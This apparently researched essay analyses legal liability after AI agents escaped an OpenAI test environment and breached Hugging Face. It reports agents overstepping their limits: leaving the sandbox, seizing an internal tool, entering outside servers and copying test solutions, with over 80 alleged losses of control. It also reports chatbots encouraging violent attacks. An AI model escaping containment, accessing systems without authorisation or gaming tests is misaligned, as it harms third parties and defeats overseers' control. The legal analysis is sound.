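Foreign governments can sue in American courts too. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, alleging that a warning to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

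### Who can sue over the Hugging Face breach?

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI but had not done so by the end of September. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), believes the reasons are structural. LASST sued OpenAI instead on September 29, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes.

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which forbids anyone to access a computer knowingly and without permission, or to cause such access. The law lets the owner of a hacked computer claim compensation, including the cost of checking for damage, so Hugging Face could use it to avoid the difficulty of recovering financial losses in negligence. LASST doesn't own the computers, so it has to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful business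 practices that cost them money or property.

LASST says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach. A 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court supports this argument. The court allowed a medical association to sue an insurer under the same law because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy. LASST would have to show that its briefings were a response to the breach and not preparation for the lawsuit.

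OpenAI's best defence may be that nobody at the company knew the agents were entering Hugging Face. LASST replies that OpenAI had plenty of warning. It alleges that the agents reached the internet by May 26 and took control of an internal software tool on June 26. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later. If a court accepts that timeline, it would be strong evidence of carelessness. But the computer crime law requires knowledge, and knowing that agents have escaped before is different from knowing that they are inside a particular company's servers.

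LASST wants an injunction, not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents. The law already forbids this, but an injunction would let a judge punish a breach as contempt of court. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

#### Why OpenAI can't blame the agents

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

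OpenAI therefore can't defend itself in California by saying it isn't responsible because the agents chose to attack Hugging Face. The same is true of a business that uses an agent somebody else developed. Without this rule, a developer might argue that an agent's unexpected decision broke the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

Yao describes Section 1714.46 as barring AI autonomy only as a standalone defence. The claimant still has to prove the case, and OpenAI can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it could not have foreseen the attack, or that someone else was partly at fault. The section also doesn't establish the knowledge that the computer crime law requires, so LASST still has to show what OpenAI's own people knew and did.

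#### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the same breach on November 16. The state doesn't have to show that it lost anything, so it avoids LASST's difficulty in establishing a right to sue.

California Attorney General Bonta also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure test environments while using an environment with known flaws to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and put growth ahead of safety.

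According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have hurt nobody, but the gap supports Bonta's claim that the public had an incomplete picture. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

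The state's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, with river pollution as a traditional example. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta sees a danger to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends to modern companies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a maker of opioid painkillers, partly because the company had no control over the drugs after selling them. OpenAI controlled the computers its agents ran on, which helps California's case. But the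 state also has to persuade a judge that the danger reaches the general public, even though the breach mainly affected one company and a few others.

Bonta wants court orders that would end the alleged practices and remove the danger. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, restitution, and any profits from the violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the restitution as money for people and organisations that suffered losses. Under this law, restitution usually means returning money the defendant took, such as a misled customer's subscription fee, so it probably wouldn't pay for Hugging Face's investigation.

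OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organisations, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the first point, but they don't rebut the accusation that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards after the breach, not before it.

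More states may follow. Axios reports that more than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

### What changes in Europe on December 9

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product under strict liability. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm.

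If the woman with epilepsy had lived in France and used a model released in 2027, her parents would have to present enough facts to make their claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as its tests of the model's medical advice, with protections for trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the product was defective.

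The court would also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Breaches of the EU's safety rules for AI could therefore help victims win compensation. Once a claimant established a defect, the court would presume that it caused any harm typical of such a defect.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes a defect, or its link to the harm, excessively difficult to prove even after the developer has disclosed its evidence. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Together they go further than Ramakrishnan's proposal for American courts, because they cover causation as well as carelessness or defect.

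The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim, so a European company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive. Individuals can't claim for property or data they use only for work.

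Developers can still escape liability if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier AI, although EU countries may restrict it. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so people harmed by some downloadable models may have no claim against the developers.

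The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps. It covered claims that depend on fault under national law, which could include claims by businesses and victims of discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whom the Product Liability Directive does not cover therefore depend on the ordinary law of each country.

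### What two bills in Congress would add

Senators Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act would settle the US dispute over whether AI is a product by classifying it as one. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer in federal court over a defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A business that deployed an AI system could be liable like a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use contracts to make customers give up these rights, and states could still pass stronger laws.

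This would help a family suing over a chatbot more than it would help Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test.

The SAFE AI Act targets escaped agents more directly. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), this discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Hugging Face incident fits that description almost exactly. If the liability didn't depend on carelessness, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to prove only what OpenAI's agents did and what the damage cost, not what OpenAI should have done differently. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

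## Can an AI company or its executives be prosecuted?

American prosecutors can charge a company as well as the people who work for it, and AI developers are not exempt. The Hugging Face breach would still be hard to prosecute, because the main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers on purpose, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to do that.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, discussed the long reports on the breach at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" would make them read like an indictment that included the defendant's own confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

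### How a company acquires a guilty mind

For most crimes, prosecutors must prove something about the defendant's state of mind. People act intentionally if they mean to do something, and knowingly if they are aware that they are doing it. They act recklessly if they know about a serious risk and take it without good reason. A few crimes, mostly ones involving a death, require only criminal negligence, which means failing to notice a risk so obvious that missing it is far worse than ordinary carelessness.

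A company has no mind of its own, so courts look at the minds of its employees. In federal cases, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime while doing the company's work and at least partly for its benefit, even if the company forbade it. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to improve a model's test score, the engineer and OpenAI could both be guilty.

An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. An analysis published by Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, gives the example of a struggling hospital that uses an agent to bill the government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law, but after several months the agent starts entering false codes that raise the bills. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts knowingly and wilfully, and nobody at the hospital knew. The legal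 position would change if a manager noticed the false codes and left the agent running.

Prosecutors can sometimes add together what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury do this in a case against the Bank of New England, where some employees knew the rules on reporting large cash withdrawals and others knew what a customer was withdrawing. A jury could combine one OpenAI team's knowledge of an escape with another team's knowledge of what the next test involved. But this works better for knowledge than for intent. A 2009 ruling quoted by Mondaq held that a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

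### The federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Most of these elements are easy to prove for the Hugging Face breach. Almost any computer connected to the internet is a protected computer. Hugging Face hadn't authorised the agents' access, and the agents took test solutions from its database.

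The requirement that the defendant act "intentionally" makes prosecution difficult. Johnson cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI's staff did not connect their own incident with Hugging Face's until July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

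*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggests a way around this using another part of the law, which mentions recklessness. A company might be reckless, it argues, if it tells a very capable model to exploit software flaws, turns off its safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. That may well be reckless, but the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the break-in itself was intentional.

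Prosecutors might also struggle to prove damage, which the law defines as impairing data or a computer system. Copying the answers to a test doesn't obviously impair either.

Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 civil case in which a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. But Porsche meant to send the update to the car, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from other people's computers.

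#### What if the company knew that agents escape?

Earlier escapes could help prosecutors prove what OpenAI knew. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it didn't know this might happen. If he is right, the next breach will be easier to prosecute than the one in July.

American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The earlier escapes that LASST alleges in its civil suit could have made OpenAI's staff suspicious. If emails showed that a manager thought agents were probably inside other companies' computers and told staff not to check, a prosecutor could argue that the manager knew about the break-ins and chose to let them continue.

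Nobody has published such an email. California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times is weaker evidence, because an agent can escape a test environment without entering anyone else's computer. Knowing that something may happen is also different from intending it. For example, an airline knows that its planes will sometimes hit birds but doesn't intend them to.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's computer crime unit for cybersecurity, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider bringing a charge for these hacks under current law.

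### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, went to trial over an experiment that spread across the internet and did far more harm than he wanted. In November 1988, he released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, to show how weak network security was. He had designed it to limit its copying, but he badly underestimated how fast it would spread, and it crashed computers at universities, military sites and research centres across the United States. When he realised this, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it.

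A jury convicted Morris under the hacking law, and the trial judge gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that prosecutors needed to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. In United States v. Morris (1991), the appeals court disagreed, ruling that they only had to prove he intended to get into computers without permission.

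Cohen and colleagues think the case supports charges over AI agents, because the worm kept spreading without further direction from Morris. The case does show that a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone chose each victim or wanted any damage. But Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, partly by guessing their passwords, and deliberately released it himself before losing control of how fast it spread.

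The case would be a much better precedent if a developer told its agents to get into strangers' computers for an experiment meant to be harmless and the agents then caused damage. But OpenAI told its agents to attack targets inside a test, and they left the test on their own.

### What prosecutors have done

Cohen and colleagues note that an executive order of June 2, 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

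Tucker reports that by September 24, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the AI companies' breaches. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau needed to use its resources against people who created models to commit crimes. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke criminal law.

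Former officials disagree about how far prosecutors could go. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that made it. Raj's view fits the wording of the hacking law better, at least on the facts the companies have published.

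#### Florida's criminal inquiry

Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) reports that Florida Attorney General Uthmeier began investigating OpenAI and later widened the investigation to consider criminal charges. Uthmeier accuses the company of facilitating the Florida State University shooting, in which a gunman killed two people. The investigation was still under way on September 8, according to Rohrer's *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (2026). Later that month, Uthmeier requested an injunction in his civil suit, which doesn't require him to prove a crime. On September 29, Rohrer still described criminal charges as only a possibility.

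Florida can punish people who help or encourage a crime as if they had committed it themselves, but it has to prove that they intended the crime to happen. ChatGPT's messages to the gunman may look like encouragement, but Uthmeier would still need to prove that someone at OpenAI intended a shooting.

A British case shows the same gap. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and it called the plan "very wise". Police later caught him on royal grounds with a crossbow. The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail acted. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on crimes arranged by AI agents, argues that the chatbot's words would probably have been enough to convict a human of encouraging the crime. But the chatbot couldn't have a guilty mind, and the judge didn't focus on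 whether Replika's maker was responsible.

### Baker's case for prison

In Baker (2026), *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker compares AI executives to drivers who know that alcohol makes an accident much more likely and drive anyway. He argues that Altman, Musk and the others know AI is dangerous and are risking other people's lives for money. If their companies cause a disaster, he thinks they should face, and fear, the possibility of spending much of the rest of their lives in prison.

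Baker is thinking of disasters well short of human extinction. In his examples, an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, falsifies the results of a drug trial, or wrecks a bank's records. He expects state prosecutors to find ways to bring charges in cases like these under existing law.

The threat of prison can deter executives more than damages or fines do, because a company can pay those with shareholders' money, while an executive has to serve a prison sentence in person.

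The comparison with drunk driving supports a different policy from the one Baker proposes. Driving with too much alcohol in the blood is a crime even if the driver gets home safely, so police can arrest drunk drivers before they hurt anyone. An equivalent law for AI would make it a crime to run dangerous tests without specified safeguards, even if no agent escaped. Legislators would first have to decide which tests are dangerous and which safeguards are enough. That would mean writing safety rules in advance, which many supporters of liability hoped to avoid.

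Drunk driving laws also depend on a clear limit for blood alcohol, which police can measure quickly at the roadside. To catch a developer before an accident, somebody would have to inspect its test environment, and there is no agreed measure of how safe that environment is.

Some states already punish people for creating dangers. Pennsylvania, for example, makes it a felony to recklessly risk a catastrophe using fire, explosives or other means of causing widespread damage. A prosecutor might try to apply such a law to a developer that ignored repeated escapes by a model able to shut down a power grid. The law would be poorly suited to the Hugging Face breach, because that breach did limited damage and put no one in obvious physical danger.

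### When executives answer for their company's failures

American law normally punishes executives only for something they did, ordered or knowingly allowed. Mondaq cites rulings that executives can't be imprisoned merely for being a wrongdoer's superior and must be personally to blame in some way.

The main exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in food and drug cases. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's general manager over shipments of mislabelled and substandard drugs. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he knew about the shipments.

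The Supreme Court explained how far this liability extends in United States v. Park (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses, wrote to him about them, and found rodents there again when they returned. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted, but he was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had failed to do so. An executive can still argue in defence that the violation was impossible to prevent.

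Prison sentences under the doctrine are rare but possible. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of Quality Egg, a company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak.

A prosecutor usually couldn't use the doctrine against the head of an AI company. It lets prosecutors hold an executive responsible for breaking a particular kind of safety law, and Congress has passed no such law for frontier AI. The doctrine might apply to an AI product that counts as a medical device, because the same food and drug law covers devices. It wouldn't help prosecutors under the hacking law, which requires intent.

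Mondaq suggests that legislatures could extend the doctrine to AI agents. For instance, Congress could make it a minor crime for a developer's agent to enter an outsider's computer during a test, and hold the executive in charge of testing responsible. That executive would have a strong reason to ask about every escape.

Such a law would probably carry short sentences. For a first offence without intent to defraud or mislead, the food and drug law allows at most a year in prison, and courts are reluctant to drop the requirement to prove a guilty mind when the punishment is severe. So Baker's decades in prison would still require proof of something much worse than a failure to supervise.

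Park's case also depended on letters from inspectors, which made it hard for him to say that nobody had told him about the rodents. If an official or outside evaluator gave an AI executive a similar warning and the company ran the test again, the executive would have much less of an excuse.

### The Uber death in Arizona

Prosecutors have already had to decide who was to blame when an automated system killed someone. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Investigators found that Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

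The car's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Eight months later, the National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks poorly and supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of probation.

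Vasquez's mistake was easy to describe to a jury, while Uber's failures came from many decisions by different people. If prosecutors treated an AI breach the same way, they might charge the engineer on duty but not the managers who set the schedule and decided how much monitoring to pay for. That would give those managers little reason to spend more on safety.

### Proposals for new crimes

On October 1, 2026, Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the hacking law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes it as a plan.

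A Chinese-language report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the main terms of a US senator's bill on liability for AI agents. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute. Murphy said executives could go to jail if their products did damage.

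For developers, this would remove the obstacle in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it knew they were capable of it. A trial would be about whether its precautions were reasonable, much as in a negligence suit, but prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

Hawley has described a narrower standard, saying the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A company is reckless only if it was aware of the risk, which a "should have known" standard doesn't require. Whether a developer could commit a crime through carelessness alone would therefore depend on the final wording.

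Florida Attorney General Uthmeier wants criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots help people commit crimes. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* lists heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship, in which an outsider works inside a company after a case to check whether it is keeping its promises. Amodei has proposed similar embedded evaluators, but a monitor would arrive only after a crime.

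Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, would create new crimes for companies that knowingly offer children AI companions that produce or solicit sexual content, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Murphy cosponsor bipartisan bill protecting children from AI chatbots*. This approach is simpler because prosecutors would have to show what the company knew about a product it chose to offer, rather than what the chatbot intended.

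Legislators could do the same for agents by punishing the reckless release or testing of a dangerous system. Britain's hacking law has a similar gap to the American one, because its basic offence requires intent to gain unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be a crime. Krook would go further and create strict liability offences for developers whose systems harm the public or pose systemic risks.

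An offence of reckless testing seems the best of these options for a case like OpenAI's. It would apply to decisions people made, such as switching off safeguards and restarting tests after an escape. Prosecutors would still need to show that somebody understood the danger. A strict liability offence would be easier to prove, but it would punish even a developer that had taken every known precaution.

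### Objections to prosecuting developers

A broad new crime could cover people lawmakers never meant to prosecute. Security experts complained for years that the hacking law was too broad, and in 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed it in Van Buren v. United States, partly because the government's reading would have criminalized breaking ordinary workplace computer rules. If developers could be convicted because they should have known their agents could hack, a student who published a small agent might risk prosecution as much as OpenAI would. A law could avoid some of this by covering only the most capable models or by requiring recklessness.

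The threat of prosecution could also discourage companies from disclosing breaches. Much of what the public knows about these breaches comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own records, and Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything. If, as Ohm says, such reports read almost like confessions, a company's lawyers may advise it to search less thoroughly in future.

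Congress could require developers to report escapes. Ohm told the Senate hearing that no current law makes AI companies report when someone hacks or misuses their most advanced models. American companies have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, although their employees do. A reporting law could therefore make it a crime to hide an escape and promise lighter treatment to people who report promptly. Prosecutors could prove concealment more easily than an intention to hack, because somebody has to decide to hide what happened.

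A recklessness offence might even encourage some record-keeping. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down why they reduced a model's safeguards, how they planned to contain it and who approved the test, because a documented analysis of the risks can be a good defence. But prosecutors could use the same document to convict a manager if it showed that staff had warned of an escape and the manager had gone ahead without fixing the problem.

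Prosecutors may also choose their targets for political reasons. Baker himself doesn't trust Blanche, who used to be President Trump's personal lawyer. He expects that after a major AI disaster, Blanche would most likely prosecute to extract a payoff for dropping the case. It would be hard to tell a political case from a legitimate one, because there are only a few frontier developers and a crime such as failing to take reasonable precautions is vague.

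Baker proposes relying on the states, and Hawley and Murphy's bill would also give state attorneys general a role. Involving the states would make it harder for a president to protect a favoured company. But most state attorneys general are elected, and one of them could bring a popular case against an AI company even if every other prosecutor had rejected the case.

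## Can a rich company simply pay and carry on?

A state attorney general who wins a popular case may get only money, and the largest AI developers have a great deal of it. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay a group of states at least $12 billion over harm to teenagers. Florida was not among them, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

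Penalties are often smaller than the harm a company does, or than what it gains by taking the risk. People who object that a rich company can simply pay and carry on often combine this point with the mostly mistaken claim that such a company doesn't care about penalties because it can afford them.

### Companies avoid costs they could afford

Alphabet, which owns Google, made an operating profit of $40.58 billion between July and September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). It still wouldn't pay $500 million for electricity that it could buy for $300 million.

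The same reasoning applies to the developer that could spend $200 million on testing and cut its expected damages by $400 million. Testing leaves it $200 million better off whether its annual revenue is $1 billion or $500 billion. However rich it is, it has a reason to test if it expects to pay for the full harm, with damages raised to offset the chance that it escapes liability.

Shareholders want a large company to save $200 million as much as they want a small one to. Individuals differ from companies in this respect, because a $100 parking fine bothers a millionaire less than a student. Finland sets some fines according to income for this reason.

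A rich company is also a better target for lawsuits because it can pay a large award in full, which attracts lawyers who work for a share of the winnings. Rogers's study of medical devices found that safety improved most at large companies once they lost their protection from lawsuits.

However, a large company may gain more from taking a risk. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by November. If releasing a model six months early raised a year's revenue by 1 percent, Anthropic would take in an extra $810 million, while a developer with $1 billion in revenue would take in an extra $10 million. A $400 million saving in expected damages would outweigh the smaller developer's gain but not Anthropic's.

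### The maximum penalties in the new AI laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It lets the state attorney general seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). The penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for them (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

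The European Union's AI Act bases its largest fines on a company's revenue. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For practices the Act bans outright, such as some kinds of harmful manipulation, the limit for large companies is 7 percent or €35 million.

The difference is enormous for the companies in this dispute. From July to September 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), Anthropic's was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and Meta's was $64.6 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*).

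| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Time needed to take in $1 million | 3 percent of a year's revenue at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | 1 minute | $15.3 billion |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | 2 minutes | $7.8 billion |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | 8 minutes | $2.0 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 13 minutes | $1.2 billion |

The last column assumes a year of four such quarters. The EU bases the maximum on the previous financial year, so the real figure would be lower for companies growing this fast.

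OpenAI is reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) describes that figure as unverified. The valuation is about 400,000 times New York's $3 million penalty.

An amendment cut New York's penalties to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. OpenAI would have taken in $30 million in less than seven hours, so even the original penalties would have had little effect. The amendment may have given up something more valuable, the attorney general's power to ask for an injunction. The earlier text, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), included that power, while the new penalty section mentions only money.

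The New York and California penalties apply when a developer fails to publish a safety document, makes certain false statements, doesn't report a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework. They are not meant to compensate people for harm, but someone hurt by a model can still bring an ordinary tort claim.

But a penalty for failing to report an incident has to exceed what the company gains by hiding it. Suppose reporting an escape would add $100 million to the developer's expected damages because victims would sue. A $1 million penalty wouldn't persuade it to report even if it were sure to be caught, and it would have even less reason to report if it thought nobody would find out.

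### Penalties counted by the violation

California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is using against OpenAI, has a much lower limit of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 or so times that OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, each defendant would owe at most about $200,000. If the judge instead counted each of ten million customers who had read a misleading safety promise, the maximum would be $25 billion.

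Courts sometimes penalize each violation separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 a violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

In October 2026, New Mexico judge Francis Mathew went much further, ordering Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading people about how it protected their data. The state's lawsuit grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Vanian (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty*, reports that a jury found more than 43 million violations, which came to $219.5 billion at up to $5,000 each before Mathew reduced the penalty. Meta expects to win on appeal. Interest runs at 15 percent a year, so if the full penalty stands, each year of delay will add $3.75 billion.

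A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about 12 percent of its 2025 revenue, in a state with only about two million people. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026). Meta's chief legal officer said the ruling made it "all but impossible to do business" in the state.

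A frontier developer therefore can't assume that a penalty of a few thousand dollars per violation will add up to a small sum, or easily predict the total. An executive deciding whether to delay a model may give little weight to a penalty that a judge will set years later and that could be $200,000 or $25 billion.

### How far a jury can go

Punitive damages could make up for penalties that are too small, but the US Supreme Court has limited them.

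In BMW of North America v. Gore (1996), an Alabama doctor sued after learning that BMW had repainted the car he bought as new. A jury awarded him $4,000 for the loss in value and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court reduced to $2 million. The US Supreme Court held that even the reduced award, at 500 times the loss, violated the Constitution. It told courts to consider how badly the defendant had behaved, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the civil penalties set by legislatures for similar conduct.

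State Farm v. Campbell (2003) made the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages more important. An insurer had refused to settle a claim against a customer, leaving him exposed to a judgment far above his cover. A jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages, and the compensatory award was $1 million. The Supreme Court threw out the punitive award and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the compensation was already large, punitive damages of about the same size might be the limit. The Court also said that a defendant's wealth can't justify an otherwise unconstitutional award, so a jury can't multiply the damages merely because OpenAI could pay them.

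In the example of the $10 billion harm, the effect of these limits depends on how likely the developer thinks it is that it will have to pay. If a court would award only compensatory damages, the developer tests the model only if it puts that chance above 50 percent. Punitive damages of the same size lower the threshold to 25 percent. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation would lower it to 5 percent, but the total would be $100 billion, which some developers couldn't pay.

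The BMW ruling leaves some room for higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect. This would help a victim who learned only after a long investigation that the attacker was an escaped AI agent.

The comparison with civil penalties could help developers, though. In BMW's case the Court noted that Alabama's maximum civil penalty for a deceptive trade practice was $2,000. A developer facing punitive damages for hiding an escape in New York could point out that the legislature had set the civil penalty for that offence at $1 million.

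### The people who decide may not pay

Shareholders bear most of a company's penalty, and the executives who took the risk may have left by the time the company has to pay. New Mexico's jury considered statements Facebook made between 2010 and 2021. Someone who ran a department there in 2010 could have collected a salary and sold shares for 16 years before the judge set the penalty.

When a victim sues executives personally, the executives can often pass the cost to their company or its insurer. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets a company pay its executives' legal bills, damages and settlements in lawsuits by outsiders, provided they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company. The company can also buy insurance for them, although California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages.

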